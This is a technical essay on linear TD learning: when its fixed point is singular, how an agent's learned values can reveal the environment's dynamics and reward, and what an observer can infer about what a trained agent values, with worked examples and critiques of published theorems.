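Wu and colleagues call rank invariance a mild condition. With independent features, it fails only if γP_Φ has an eigenvalue equal to 1, where P_Φ is the matrix that predicts the next features from the current ones. With k features, this can happen for at most k values of γ. They note that a slight change in γ then restores the condition.

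With equal updates in the two-state chain,

A = ½(5 − 50γ/9)

which vanishes only at γ = 0.9. The table shows what happens on either side.

| γ | A | Change in w if b rises by 0.01 | Average TD updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.11 | 0.009 | converge |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.036 | converge |
| 0.89 | 0.028 | 0.36 | converge slowly |
| 0.9 | 0 | no unique solution | stay put or drift |
| 0.91 | −0.028 | −0.36 | diverge |
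| 0.99 | −0.25 | −0.04 | diverge |

At γ = 0.89 the weights are formally determined, but an error of 0.01 in b moves w by 0.36 and the estimate for state 2 by 0.72. With a step size of 0.5, the learner also needs about 50 average updates to halve its distance from the solution, whereas it needs between two and three with on-policy data at γ = 0.9. When γ is above 0.9, A is negative, so each update pushes the weight further from the fixed point. At γ = 0.95 and a step size of 0.1, the distance doubles about every 50 updates.

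Changing γ slightly makes the solution unique but not useful. With the reward (−0.8, 0.4) and equal updates, b is zero whatever γ is, so w = 0 is the only solution for every γ except 0.9. At γ = 0.89, the true values are about (0.83, 1.84), but the estimates are (0, 0). On-policy data at the same discount factor give (0.94, 1.88). The feature can't represent the true values exactly once γ has changed, and when the system is nearly singular, that small mismatch is enough to cause a large error.

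A learner can estimate A from pairs of successive feature vectors, without rewards. An estimate from finite data will almost never be exactly singular, even when A is, so it is more useful to compare the estimate's distance from singularity with its statistical error. In the two-state chain, if the estimate is 0.03 with an error of 0.05, an observer can't determine the sign of A, or therefore whether TD learning would converge.

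### How λ changes the answer

TD(λ) can also avoid a singular A, because its blended targets depend less on the current estimates as λ rises. At λ = 1, A becomes ΦᵀDΦ, which is positive definite if the features are linearly independent and every state gets some updates.

In the two-state chain at γ = 0.9, suppose the learner starts equally often from each state and then follows the policy for as many steps as the blended targets need. A rises from 0 at λ = 0 to about 0.09 at λ = 0.25, about 0.25 at λ = 0.5 and 2.5 at λ = 1. This is close to the effect of lowering the discount factor to

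G = (1 − λ)γ/(1 − λγ)

which Hutter and colleagues call the λ-weighted discount factor. For λ = 0.5 it is 0.82, and TD(0) with that discount factor has an A of 0.23. Unlike a change in γ, though, a change in λ leaves the true values as they were. The feature can still express them, so with the reward (−0.8, 0.4) and any λ above 0, the unique solution is the correct weight of 1.

A small λ isn't always enough to stop divergence. At γ = 0.99, A is still about −0.2 at λ = 0.5 and reaches zero near λ = 0.89. A designer who gradually raises λ to fix a diverging learner would therefore pass through a point where the system is singular.

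### The flat-extrema theorem

All of these conditions depend on the dynamics or the weighting, except for features with a special structure such as blocks. Hutter and colleagues make a stronger claim, that a property of the features alone decides whether the data determine the weights. They consider what they call natural algorithms, which are all methods that converge to the fixed point of a projected Bellman equation. This includes any projection onto the features, not just the one in TD learning.

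A function of the states has a flat maximum if the states where it reaches its maximum have positive probability under the stationary distribution. A flat minimum is defined in the same way, and a function with both has flat extrema. In a continuous state space, a plateau is a flat maximum but a sharp peak is not. Hutter and colleagues state in Theorem 5.1 that natural algorithms converge to the weights of the true value function if and only if every nonzero linear combination of the features has flat extrema. They assume that the features can express the true value function.

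If true, this would be a severe restriction. Even a simple feature like a robot's position along a track would violate it, because position reaches its maximum only at the end of the track. State aggregation would satisfy it, and Hutter and colleagues recommend aggregation as a safe choice for all natural algorithms.

The proof uses an intermediate result, Theorem 7.1. Hutter and colleagues allow a second set of functions ψ to replace the features on the left of each average in the projected system. Theorem 7.1 states that ambiguity (a non-trivial null space) holds exactly when, for some nonzero combination φ of the features, there is a function f that meets two conditions. The values of f must lie between the minimum and maximum of φ, and for each ψ, the stationary average of ψφ must equal G times the stationary average of ψf. Here f represents the average next value of φ.

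To find such an f, Hutter and colleagues start with φ/G, which satisfies the equations but has a maximum that is too large by a factor of 1/G. They cut off the top and spread the removed part over the rest of the state space in a way that preserves all the averages. The cut leaves a gap below the maximum proportional to 1 − G, and the removed part has to fit into it. If the maximum isn't flat, the peak covers a shrinking share of the states as G approaches 1, so the removed part shrinks faster than the gap and eventually fits. They treat the minimum the same way.

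Hutter and colleagues present Theorem 5.3 as a guide to finding algorithms that converge with features other than state aggregation. The theorem requires each ψ to have a stationary average of 1, so that the stationary average of ψφ is a weighted average of φ. It states that the algorithms with a given set of ψ converge if and only if, for one of the ψ, the weighted average of every combination φ is either at least G times the maximum of φ or at most G times its minimum.

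### Two counterexamples

The checks from here on are fresh calculations and not published criticism, but a reader can repeat each of them by hand.

Hutter and colleagues describe finite state spaces as a special case of their setting. With finitely many states, each of positive probability, every function has flat extrema, because it reaches its maximum in at least one state. Theorem 5.1 would therefore make every choice of features safe in every such environment. The two-state chain with equal updates and γ = 0.9 is a counterexample, because its feature has a flat maximum in state 2 and a flat minimum in state 1, but A is zero. Equal updates are within the theorem's scope, because a suitable ψ covers off-policy data. The partner f also exists. It is the average next feature (2, 1.78), whose values both lie between 1 and 2.

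The other direction fails for on-policy TD. Let the state be a position s between 0 and 1, and let every step lead to a uniformly random position. The stationary distribution is uniform. The single feature φ(s) = s reaches its maximum only at s = 1, which has probability zero, so the theorem predicts failure. But

A = ∫s² ds − γ∫s × ½ ds = 1/3 − γ/4

which is positive for every γ below 1. At γ = 0.9, the reward s − 0.45 has the true values V(s) = s, and TD learning finds them, with A = b = 0.108 and w = 1.

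### Where the proof breaks

The first gap is in Theorem 7.1, whose proof turns f into dynamics by choosing some transition function with f as the average next value of φ. The proof doesn't require the new dynamics to keep the stationary distribution or to reproduce the averages that the Bellman template fixes. In the example with uniform positions, setting f to 20/27 (about 0.74) in every state satisfies the equation at γ = 0.9. The average next position is then 0.74 from every state, so the uniform distribution, whose mean is 0.5, can't be stationary. The average of φ times the next φ also becomes 0.37, although the template fixes it at 0.25. The paper's appendix proves that P never increases a function's norm under its stationary weighting, which rules out such an f for on-policy TD.

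The second gap is that the proof of Theorem 5.1 constructs f only for functions without flat extrema, and only for G close enough to 1. It doesn't show that flat extrema rule f out, which the other half of the "if and only if" requires. The restriction on G also matters because, with uniform positions and on-policy TD, no f exists for G below 2/3, even with the freedom that Theorem 7.1 allows. Hutter and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that ambiguity becomes less likely as the discount factor falls, but their definition of flat extrema doesn't include the discount factor.

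No condition on the features alone can be exact. A slower version of the two-state chain, which leaves state 1 with probability 1/2 and state 2 with probability 1/9, has the same stationary distribution as the original. With equal updates, it also has the same features, ψ and discount factor. Yet A is 0.125 in the slower chain and 0 in the original, so any correct test must take P into account.

The proof above shows that state aggregation is safe for TD learning under any weighting, but it isn't safe for every projection that the paper admits. One counterexample is the three-state textbook environment with Y and Y′ in one block, γ = 0.9, and (1, 1, 1) and (1.45, 1.5, 0.05) as the two ψ. The function that is 2 in X and −1 in the block gives zero in both equations, so the system is singular. These ψ are contrived, and no standard algorithm uses them.

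### What can be saved

Theorems 5.1 and 5.3 contradict each other in the two-state chain, where Theorem 5.3 is correct. With equal updates, ψ gives state 1 a weight of 1/3 and state 2 a weight of 2/3, so the weighted average of the feature is 5/3. The safe region is above 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 or below 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so 5/3 is outside it. With on-policy data, the weights are 0.1 and 0.9, and the average of 1.9 is in the safe region.

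As printed, however, the theorem requires a single ψ to work for every φ, while its proof only needs each φ to have some ψ that works. Suppose each of two states has its own feature. The ψ for state 1 fails for the function (1, 10), because the function's average under that ψ is 1, which lies between 0.9 and 9. The ψ for state 2 fails for (10, 1) for the same reason. The printed condition therefore fails even when every state has its own feature. The condition used in the proof holds in this case, because the ψ for the state with the largest absolute value always works.

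With that order and non-negative ψ, the test is valid in one direction. If every nonzero φ has a weighted average strictly outside the range from G times its minimum to G times its maximum, the system is non-singular whatever the dynamics are. In the two-state chain at γ = 0.9, this condition holds when less than a third of the updates fall on state 1. At exactly one third, a chain that always moves to state 2 makes A zero. The original chain doesn't become singular until state 1's share of the updates reaches one half, so the test is stricter than necessary for anyone who knows P. It is more useful to an observer who knows the features and the weighting but not the dynamics.

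Hutter and colleagues note that TD(λ) is known to converge on-policy and say that their results begin where the assumptions of earlier convergence proofs stop holding. Under that limit, the theorem wouldn't apply to the example with uniform positions. But the theorem includes no such exception, and the paper states that it holds for all finite-rank projections onto the features. Hutter and colleagues also exclude emphatic TD, which reweights the states, and leave open what happens when the features can't express the true values.

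An earlier account of the work, *Sufficient Conditions for Divergence in Projected Bellman Equation Methods* (Yang-Zhao, 2018), claims less. This honours thesis, supervised by Hutter, looks for conditions under which these methods fail but doesn't present them as necessary. It also treats finite and continuous state spaces separately. Its more limited claims are closer to what the published construction can support, since that construction produces failures for discount factors near 1 and functions without flat extrema.

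In an appendix, Wu and colleagues correct results in four earlier papers on the convergence of TD and related methods. The paper by Hutter and colleagues is not one of the four. The errors do not affect Lemma A.1, which links the null space to a family of rewards, because its proof keeps the true dynamics throughout.

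## What further information would single out one reward and one transition model?

Even when A is non-singular and the weights are unique, many combinations of rewards and transition matrices can produce those weights. Singling out one combination requires information beyond the value estimates. Some information reveals the dynamics, while other information reveals the part of the reward that the features don't capture. The simplest case is exact values, where the only remaining ambiguity is the trade-off between reward and dynamics.

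### Values for several known rewards

When transitions are random, a single average of next-state values usually isn't enough to determine their probabilities. But if an agent has learned values for several goals, each goal gives a different average over the same next-state probabilities. Letcher and colleagues use these averages to recover the dynamics when the observer knows the reward function for each goal.

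In their setup, the agent receives the reward on arriving in a state. Arriving in s′ under goal g is therefore worth the reward there plus the discounted value of what follows:

M(g, s′) = r_g(s′) + γV_g(s′)

The action value Q_g(s, a) is the average of M(g, s′) over the possible next states. Let M be the matrix with one row per goal and one column per state, P(s, a) the column of next-state probabilities, and Q(s, a) the column of action values for the different goals. Then

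MP(s, a) = Q(s, a)

The observer can compute M and Q from the agent's values, its policy and the known rewards, so only P(s, a) is unknown. (Each row of M is a value function in the sense of the earlier sections, because it includes the reward in the state itself.)

P-learning starts from a guess P₀ and repeatedly adds αMᵀ(Q − MP) to it, where α is a small step size. The limit for each state and action is

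M⁺Q + (I − M⁺M)P₀

where M⁺ is the pseudo-inverse, a substitute for the inverse that exists for every matrix. The first term comes from the agent's values. The second is the part of the initial guess that no goal constrains, and it disappears when M has as many linearly independent rows as there are states.

In the three-state example with values (10, 5, 0) and an average next value of 5, the result of P-learning depends on the initial guess. If the guess is that the process always moves to state 2, or that it moves to states 1 and 3 with equal probability, the equation already holds and P-learning leaves the guess unchanged. If the guess is that the process always moves to state 1, P-learning ends at (0.6, −0.2, 0). These numbers satisfy the equation, since 0.6 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 5, but they aren't valid probabilities. Letcher and colleagues describe a variant that fixes this by projecting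 each step back onto valid probabilities, though the answer still isn't unique.

In the example, a second reward removes the ambiguity. Suppose the agent also has values for a reward of 1 in state 2 and 0 elsewhere. If every state leads to state 2, these values are (9, 10, 9) and the average next value is 10, which is possible only if the next state is always state 2. If every state leads to state 1 or 3 with equal probability, the values are (0, 1, 0) and the average next value is 0, so the process never moves to state 2. The first reward's average of 5 then means it moves to states 1 and 3 with equal probability.

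Letcher and colleagues prove that in an environment with n states, n goals determine the dynamics for almost every choice of rewards. An observer who also uses the fact that probabilities sum to 1 needs only n − 1 goals. If each action has at most N possible outcomes, N − 1 goals are enough when the observer knows which outcomes are possible, and 2N − 1 are enough otherwise. A deterministic environment has N = 1, so one goal is enough even when the observer doesn't know which outcomes are possible, which matches the earlier result.

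The usual choice in practice is one goal per state, with a reward of 1 for arriving there and 0 elsewhere. If the agent follows the same policy for every goal, M is always invertible. If the policy depends on the goal, M can be singular, but only at finitely many discount factors. Letcher and colleagues construct a three-state example where M is singular only at γ = 1/√2, or about 0.71.

Suppose there is one goal per state and a single policy, and the errors in an action's values add up to at most ε over all the goals. Then the errors in its recovered next-state probabilities add up to at most 4ε/(1 − 2ε), which is about 0.04 for ε = 0.01. In deterministic environments, recovery is perfect if ε is below a threshold. The printed theorem gives this threshold as Δ(1 + γm)/2, where m is the number of actions and Δ is the smallest distance between two columns of M. This can't be right, because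 by the same theorem every method can fail once ε reaches Δ/2. The proof in the appendix gives Δ/(2(1 + γm)), which is consistent with that limit.

### How well this works on trained agents

Letcher and colleagues tested the theory on FourRooms, a grid of four connected rooms with 68 open cells and four moves. They trained agents with PQN, a deep version of Q-learning, and extracted a transition model from the learned values. They then used this model to plan routes for two goals the agents had never trained on. Each version of the experiment used ten training runs.

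| Version | What a move does | Training goals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | always goes the chosen way | 1, with random noise in the reward | no error in the model, optimal plans |
| Windy | goes the chosen way half the time, otherwise turns left or right | 4 | within about 1% of the optimal return |
| Teleporting | four cells send the agent to a random cell of the opposite room | 20 | within about 0.1% of the optimal return |

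The first two results match the theory. In the windy version, the researchers limited each move's outcomes to the current cell and its four neighbours, so N is 5 and the theory requires four goals. The teleporting version did better than the guarantee, which requires about as many goals as there are cells. Ruling out negative probabilities in the extraction method probably helped, because most moves in that version have one certain outcome, and a distribution with a single outcome has little room to vary. However, the windy and teleporting results measure the quality of plans for two goals, and a plan can be good even if the model is wrong in places the route doesn't visit.

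The results on continuous tasks are more surprising. In Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, the agents trained on only four goals, although the theory requires infinitely many for this kind of reward. Each goal was to bring the fingertip within 0.2 of a given point. The learned action values were poor, with a normalized squared error of 0.57, but the error of the extracted model was only 0.00012. Policies planned in that model were close to optimal on three new tasks, including reaching a target velocity, even though all the training rewards concerned position.

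One likely reason for the gap between 0.57 and 0.00012 is that P-learning depends on how well the values agree from one step to the next. Small disagreements can accumulate into value errors up to 1/(1 − γ) times as large, or 100 times at the experiment's γ of 0.99. Values can therefore be far from the truth and still be nearly consistent with the true dynamics.

The extraction method may also have contributed. The transition model predicted the change from the current state, and its predictions started close to zero, so it initially predicted that almost nothing moves. This is nearly correct for a physical system over a short time step, so the prediction error would be small before any learning. The planning results are better evidence that the values contained the dynamics, because a model that predicts the arm never moves can't be used to plan how to reach a target velocity.

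Letcher and colleagues also trained networks of 42 sizes on Reacher, ten times each. Agents that earned more reward had more accurate extracted models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between return and model error. The comparison is across network sizes, so it doesn't show that more accurate dynamics models caused the better performance.

In MountainCar, where a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, one agent trained on four target positions and another on four target velocities. Their extracted models differed from each other by 0.00017 and from the true dynamics by about 0.007, roughly 42 times as much. Letcher and colleagues interpret this as evidence that agents with very different objectives can encode similar models. But any error the two models share may come from the extraction, which used the same kind of network and training procedure for both.

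### Unknown rewards undo the gain

All of these results require the observer to know the rewards. An unfinished draft of the paper by Letcher and colleagues notes that the results extend to rewards that depend on the current state and action, again with the rewards known. If they are unknown, any transition model fits any number of goals. Pick a transition model P′ and set

r_g(s, a) = Q_g(s, a) − γ × (average V_g of the next state under P′)

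for every goal. The Bellman equation then holds for all of them. Each new goal adds one equation per state and action, but it also adds one unknown reward, so the transition probabilities stay as free as they were with a single goal.

Suppose the agent with values (10, 5) has a second goal with values (2, 6), again at γ = 0.9. The second goal's reward is (0.2, 0.6) if each state loops to itself and (−3.4, 4.2) if the states alternate. Both transition models fit the values for both goals, and adding more goals would not distinguish them.

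The situation improves if the observer knows that the reward depends only on the current state and not on the action. The reward then cancels when the observer subtracts one action's value from another's:

Q_g(s, a) − Q_g(s, a′) = γ × (average V_g after a − average V_g after a′)

With V = (10, 5), suppose that in state 1 action a has value 10 and action a′ has value 5.5. The gap of 4.5 equals 0.9 × 5 times the difference in the two actions' probabilities of staying in state 1, so the probabilities differ by 1. Action a must therefore always stay and a′ must always leave, and the reward in state 1 is 10 − 9 = 1. If the value of a′ were 7.75, the probabilities would differ by only 0.5. Action a could then stay with any probability from 0.5 to 1, and the reward could be anything from 1 to 3.25.

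With enough goals, the observer can generally learn how the actions' effects differ, but not the part of the effects that all actions share. One distribution per state remains unknown, so ten states and four actions leave 90 free dimensions instead of 360. The restriction doesn't help if the observer has state values for only one policy, since there are no other actions to compare.

### Choices instead of values

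*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) recovers the dynamics from an agent's actions, without access to its values. The observer gives the agent a goal, which avoids the problem of unknown rewards, and watches which action it takes.

The goals are sequences of subgoals, and in each query the agent chooses between two goals that it can't both achieve. For example, an observer might ask it to repeat a move many times and choose in advance between succeeding at most 20 times and succeeding more than 20 times. A competent agent picks the more likely option, so the observer can vary the number and learn how often the move succeeds from the point where the agent's choice switches.

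Let d be the largest number of subgoals in a sequence, and let δ bound the agent's shortfall, so that it achieves each goal with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. Richens and colleagues prove that the observer can recover each transition probability p with an error of at most

√(2p(1 − p)/((d − 1)(1 − δ)))

For p = 0.5 and d = 51, the bound is 0.1 for a perfect agent and about 0.14 for one with δ = 0.5. Reducing the bound to 0.01 requires sequences of about 5,000 subgoals. Rare transitions are harder to estimate in relative terms. At d = 51 and p = 0.01, the bound is 0.02, twice the probability.

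An experiment tested a simplified version in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. At every level of training, the agent failed completely at some goals, which makes the theoretical bound useless. The average error of the recovered probabilities still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√d, where d was the greatest depth at which the agent kept its average shortfall low.

A short-sighted agent's values are much more informative about the dynamics than its choices are. Richens and colleagues prove that optimal choices reveal nothing about the transition probabilities if every goal concerns only the next state. But at γ = 0, the value of an action for the goal of reaching state s′ is the probability that the action leads there, so an observer with these values could obtain the transition probabilities from them.

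Letcher and colleagues object that the method of Richens and colleagues requires an agent to be competent at a huge number of goals, which they put at d times the number of actions times the square of the number of states. For FourRooms at d = 50, that is about 925,000 goals, compared with the 20 that sufficed in the teleporting version. But an observer can use the method on an agent whose internal values are inaccessible.

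### One reward at several discount factors

An observer can also avoid unknown rewards by comparing values that share the same reward. Suppose an agent has value functions V₁ and V₂ for one policy and one reward, at discount factors γ₁ and γ₂. Then V₁ = r + γ₁PV₁ and V₂ = r + γ₂PV₂, and subtracting removes the reward:

P(γ₁V₁ − γ₂V₂) = V₁ − V₂

In the equation P(γ₁V₁ − γ₂V₂) = V₁ − V₂, only P is unknown. In the example with values (10, 5) at γ = 0.9, suppose the values at γ = 0.5 are (2, 1). Then γ₁V₁ − γ₂V₂ = (9, 4.5) − (1, 0.5) = (8, 4), and V₁ − V₂ is also (8, 4). The average of 8 and 4, weighted by the transition probabilities, must therefore be 8 from state 1 and 4 from state 2, so each state leads only to itself and the reward is (1, 0.5). If the states alternated, the values at γ = 0.5 would be (14/3, −5/3), so the second discount factor distinguishes the two models.

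With n states, n different discount factors are enough for almost every transition matrix and reward. They give n − 1 equations of this kind for each row of P, and the requirement that the row sum to 1 gives the last. We still need to check that the equations are independent. The following argument is a new calculation, not a published theorem.

An eigenvector of P is a pattern x across the states that one step of the chain only rescales, so Px = μx, where the number μ is its eigenvalue. A component of the reward along x contributes x/(1 − γμ) to the values, so components with different eigenvalues change at different rates as γ rises. Suppose all the eigenvalues differ and the reward has a component along every eigenvector except perhaps the constant one, which is covered by the constraint that each row of P sums to 1. Then the equations are independent. If they were dependent, some combination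 of the curves γ/(1 − γμ) would have the same value at all n discount factors, and multiplying out the denominators would give a nonzero polynomial of degree at most n − 1 with n roots, which is impossible.

Letcher and colleagues reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that several discount factors and policies are not usually enough to identify the dynamics. They prove that for any number of states from four upwards, some environments have dynamics that remain ambiguous for every reward function, even if the observer has the values for all policies and all discount factors. But their proof uses environments with three states that the agent can never leave, which makes the eigenvalue 1 occur at least three times, so it shows that exceptions exist but not that they are common.

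A three-state example shows how different transition models can produce the same values. Let the rewards be (1, 0.5, 0), and let states 1 and 3 each lead to themselves. In the first model, state 2 also leads to itself, so an agent starting there receives 0.5 forever. In the second, state 2 leads to state 1 or state 3 with equal probability, so the agent receives 0.5 once and then either 1 forever or 0 forever. The expected reward from state 2 is 0.5 at every step in both models, so the values agree at every discount factor.

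Even when the method works in theory, it may require very accurate values. Suppose the states in the (10, 5) example alternate, and the observer overestimates the value of state 1 at γ = 0.9 by 0.01, or 0.1%. The inferred probability of staying in state 1, which should be 0, is then less than 0.01 if the second discount factor is 0.5, but about 0.28 if it is 0.89. The problem tends to get worse with more states, because more discount factors have to fit between 0 and 1 and so must be closer together.

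The policy must also be the same at every discount factor, because an agent that optimizes separately for each one may choose different actions, and P would then differ between the equations. Values for several known policies under one reward can help in a similar way. With γ fixed, subtracting one policy's action values from another's again cancels r(s, a) and leaves γ times the average difference in their next-state values.

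### Observed transitions and changed environments

The most direct way to learn the dynamics is to observe state transitions. If the observer can recognize the states, the observed transition frequencies converge to P, and the exact values V then determine the reward through r = (I − γP)V.

Estimating the transition probabilities accurately enough to infer the reward can take a lot of data. In the (10, 5) example, the reward in state 2 is 4.5b − 4, where b is the chance of staying there. If b is 0.9, the reward is 0.05. After 100 visits, the standard error is 0.03 for the estimate of b and 0.135 for the reward, nearly three times the reward itself. Reducing the reward's standard error to 0.01 takes about 18,000 visits. This inference is only needed if the observer can't see the rewards during those visits.

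Estimating the reward and the dynamics jointly doesn't avoid the problem by itself, because if the reward can be anything, the values add no information about the dynamics beyond the observed moves. The values help once the observer knows something about the reward. For instance, if the reward in state 2 can't be negative, b must be at least 8/9. A wrong assumption about the reward would distort the estimated dynamics in the same way.

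Changing the environment gives information about both the reward and the transition model. Suppose the observer blocks the exit from state 2, and the agent learns the new values under the same reward. The new value of state 2 is ten times its reward, so the observer can calculate that reward. Repeating this for each state reveals the whole reward vector. The observer also sees how the values of the other states respond to each change, which generally determines the transition matrix. However, the agent must relearn its values after each change, since the old ones contain no information about the new environment.

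Changing the environment also helps when the observer sees only behaviour. Richens and colleagues cite a 2016 result by Amin and Singh that an observer can fully determine a reward from optimal policies only by seeing them in several environments.

### Linear estimates need more features or different data

With linear estimates, more goals or more discount factors can recover only the smaller model, which predicts the next features and the reward from the current features. For one policy and one state weighting, the weights at discount factors γ₁ and γ₂ satisfy

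P_Φ(γ₁w₁ − γ₂w₂) = w₁ − w₂

In the two-state chain with feature (1, 2) and on-policy data, the weight is 1 at γ = 0.9 and 0.28 at γ = 0.5. Subtracting the fixed-point equations at these two discount factors gives 0.76 P_Φ = 0.72, which yields the correct value of 0.947 for P_Φ and 0.147 for r_Φ. But all rewards satisfying r(1) + 9r(2) = 2.8 have the same r_Φ, so their weights agree at every discount factor. With k features, weights at k + 1 discount factors generally determine P_Φ and r_Φ, and more discount factors give no further information. Weights for k goals with known rewards also generally determine P_Φ, but not the full transition matrix.

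Recovering the rest of the reward requires the agent to learn from different features or different data. Enough additional features make every reward change detectable, but they don't remove the trade-off between reward and dynamics.

Weighting the states differently can reveal hidden parts of the reward without any new features. In the two-state chain, on-policy data give the equation r(1) + 9r(2) = 2.8. If the agent learns again with 1/3 of its updates in state 1 and 2/3 in state 2, the new weight w₂ satisfies r(1) + 4r(2) = 0.8w₂. An observer who knows P can then solve the two equations for r(1) and r(2).

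| Reward in states 1 and 2 | Weight with on-policy data | Weight with proportions 1/3 and 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| (−0.8, 0.4) | 1 | 1 |
| (0.1, 0.3) | 1 | 1.625 |
| (0.28, 0.28) | 1 | 1.75 |
| (2.8, 0) | 1 | 3.5 |

Each new weighting adds at most k equations, one per feature, so a problem with 1,000 states and 10 features would need at least 100 weightings. The observer also has to control the training data, or at least have several agents that learned from different data under the same reward.

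### Restrictions and assumptions about the reward

Knowing that the reward is a linear combination of known features can replace a lot of data. If r = Φθ for some vector θ, and the observer knows P and the state weighting, then θ = (I − γP_Φ)w. This gives k equations for the reward's k unknowns, so exactly one reward fits. Letcher and colleagues point out that successor features, a method for transferring what an agent has learned to new rewards, rely on the same restriction. This restriction excludes some common rewards, such as a reward for coming within a certain distance of a target in a continuous space, because representing all such targets would take infinitely many features.

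The restriction identifies the correct reward only if the true reward satisfies it. In the two-state chain, it gives (0.147, 0.295) no matter which reward on the line r(1) + 9r(2) = 2.8 the agent received. If the true reward is (−0.8, 0.4), the inferred reward has the wrong sign in state 1, and this error cannot be detected from the learned weight.

Other assumptions lead to other answers. All the rewards below fit the same weight and the same known dynamics.

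| Assumption | Reward it selects |
|---|---|
| The reward is the same in both states | (0.28, 0.28) |
| The reward is a multiple of the feature | (0.147, 0.295) |
| The sum of absolute rewards is as small as possible | (0, 0.311) |
| The sum of squared rewards is as small as possible | (0.034, 0.307) |
| The value estimates are exact | (−0.8, 0.4) |

Sparsity, the assumption that as few states as possible have a nonzero reward, doesn't give a single answer here, because (2.8, 0) and (0, 0.311) each have one nonzero entry. When the values are exact and the dynamics are unknown, assuming sparsity can also affect the inferred transition probabilities. In the (10, 5) example, the reward in state 1 is at least 1, so the sparsest solution sets the reward in state 2 to zero, which requires the probability of staying in state 2 to be 8/9.

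An observer may have good reasons to assume that the reward is sparse. People often write rewards that are zero almost everywhere, as in a maze with one goal, and the designer's notes or code might confirm that this reward is one of them. The evidence for sparsity then comes from the notes or code, since the weights only provide equations that the reward has to satisfy. Without such evidence, an algorithm designed to select sparse rewards will return one whether or not the agent's reward was sparse.

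## What can be inferred about what a trained agent values?

An observer who knows exactly which reward trained an agent may still be unable to predict what the agent will do in a new situation, because training may have stopped early or the agent may have learned to follow something that merely accompanied the reward. Asking what the agent values can mean asking which reward trained it, what it currently estimates to be valuable, or what it will choose in the future, and these questions have different answers.

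### Three targets of inference

The training reward is the vector r that produced the updates. Recovering it from the weights is subject to all three ambiguities: unknown dynamics, hidden rewards and, if A has a null space, the starting weights.

For an assumed transition matrix P′, the rationalising reward is (I − γP′)Φw, the reward that would make the agent's current value estimates exact. Hidden rewards and starting weights don't make it ambiguous, because it describes the current estimates, but it changes with P′. Letcher and colleagues suggest viewing a transition model that satisfies the Bellman equation for an agent's values as one possible belief the agent has about its environment. Each such belief has its own reward. A rationalising reward exists for every weight vector, trained or not, so its existence is no evidence that the agent pursues it. In the two-state chain, for example,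 an untrained learner with an initial weight of 3 has the rationalising reward (−2.4, 1.2).

An agent's future choices depend on whether it keeps learning. In the earlier example with values (10, 5), a change trapped the agent in state 2 unless it took an exit worth 0. If the agent relearns its values, its choice depends on the reward in state 2, but if it compares its old estimates, it will stay whatever that reward is, because 5 is more than 0. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) gives a simpler case, a thermostat wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets colder, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner and makes the room colder still, whereas anyone who described the thermostat as wanting a warm room would predict that it would warm the room.

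The table shows what matters for each question when the observer already knows w and the features.

| Question | Unknown dynamics | Hidden rewards | Starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which reward trained the agent? | matter | matter | matter if A has a null space |
| Which reward makes its estimates exact? | matter | don't matter | don't matter |
| What will it choose without further learning? | matter if it plans with a model | don't matter | don't matter |
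| What will it choose after relearning? | matter | matter | matter if the new A has a null space |

### From a high estimate to a want

An observer can infer from a state's high value estimate that the agent wants to be there only if several premises hold, and each can be false independently of the others.

A value estimate can tell us what a trained agent values only if training produced the estimate. With equal updates in the two-state chain, the estimate may reflect only the starting weight the designer chose. Retraining from several starting weights would show whether it does.

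The estimate must also reflect the rewards that follow from this state, not just its resemblance to other states. On-policy learning in the two-state chain with the reward (2.8, 0) gave state 2 the higher estimate, although it has no reward and a lower true value than state 1.

An accurate value estimate may be high only because of what comes next. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, De Font-Reaulx (2025) gives the example of Miriam, who gets vaccinated because she doesn't want the flu. He writes the value of an outcome as its intrinsic value plus the difference it makes to the expected value of other outcomes. Suppose the flu is worth −100, the vaccine cuts the risk from 10 to 4 per cent, and a sore arm is worth −1. Being vaccinated is then worth −1 + 6 = 5, but it would be worth −1 if Miriam were already immune. An observer who took the 5 for a reward would expect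 her to get vaccinated even then, and would miss that she wants to avoid the flu. De Font-Reaulx argues that inverse reinforcement learning makes this mistake when it treats people's overall preferences as their reward function.

The observer must also know the dynamics to separate the reward in a state from the value of what follows, as the (10, 5) example showed.

Finally, the agent must use the estimate when it acts. Some agents choose the action with the highest estimated value, while others have a separate policy and use value estimates only during training. Even when the estimates determine behaviour, only the differences between the available options matter, so potential shaping can turn a positive value negative without changing what the agent chooses.

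If an agent chooses by its estimates, a high estimate for a state supports the narrower conclusion that the agent will tend to enter it when the alternatives have lower estimates and the immediate rewards are equal.

### Reward or value function?

Some researchers argue that the learned value function is the better candidate for what an agent values. Steven Byrnes makes this case in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* for agents that plan with a learned model of the world. Such an agent can't use the true reward function to evaluate hypothetical plans, so it ranks them with a learned value function and a learned prediction of immediate reward. Byrnes calls these two together the agent's desires. The reward signal is external to the desires and changes them whenever they don't match the reward that arrives.

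Byrnes adds that this editing stops once the predictions are good. A child learns that eating candy predicts certain rewards. Years later, the person learns that some neural signals predict those rewards equally well, but their predictions need no correction by then, so they don't start to crave the signals.

Linear TD learning behaves the same way. Suppose a learner in the two-state chain reaches w = 1 with one feature, and the designer then adds an exact copy of that feature with a weight of 0. The average update is already zero, so the weights stay at (1, 0). A learner that starts with both features, and both weights at 0, ends at (0.5, 0.5). The two learners agree on every state they trained on, but in a new state where the original feature is 0 and the copy is 2, the first learner's estimate is 0 and the second's is 1. The redundancy is harmless during training but affects choices once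 the features differ, and knowing the training reward would not reveal this difference between the learners.

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner reaches a related conclusion about policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly to make rewarded behaviour more likely. He argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, which are usually about the task. For example, a robot rewarded for binning trash was processing information about trash at the time, not about the reward button. He also points out that training selects equally for everything that goes along with reward. If the goal is always the only red object, selecting for agents that reach the goal also selects for agents that reach red objects.

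Turner argues that convergence theorems guarantee accurate values, and for some methods a policy that maximizes reward, only if the agent has tried everything, including actions no sensible agent would try. The linear theory supports this, since the reward in a state that is never updated has no effect on the weights.

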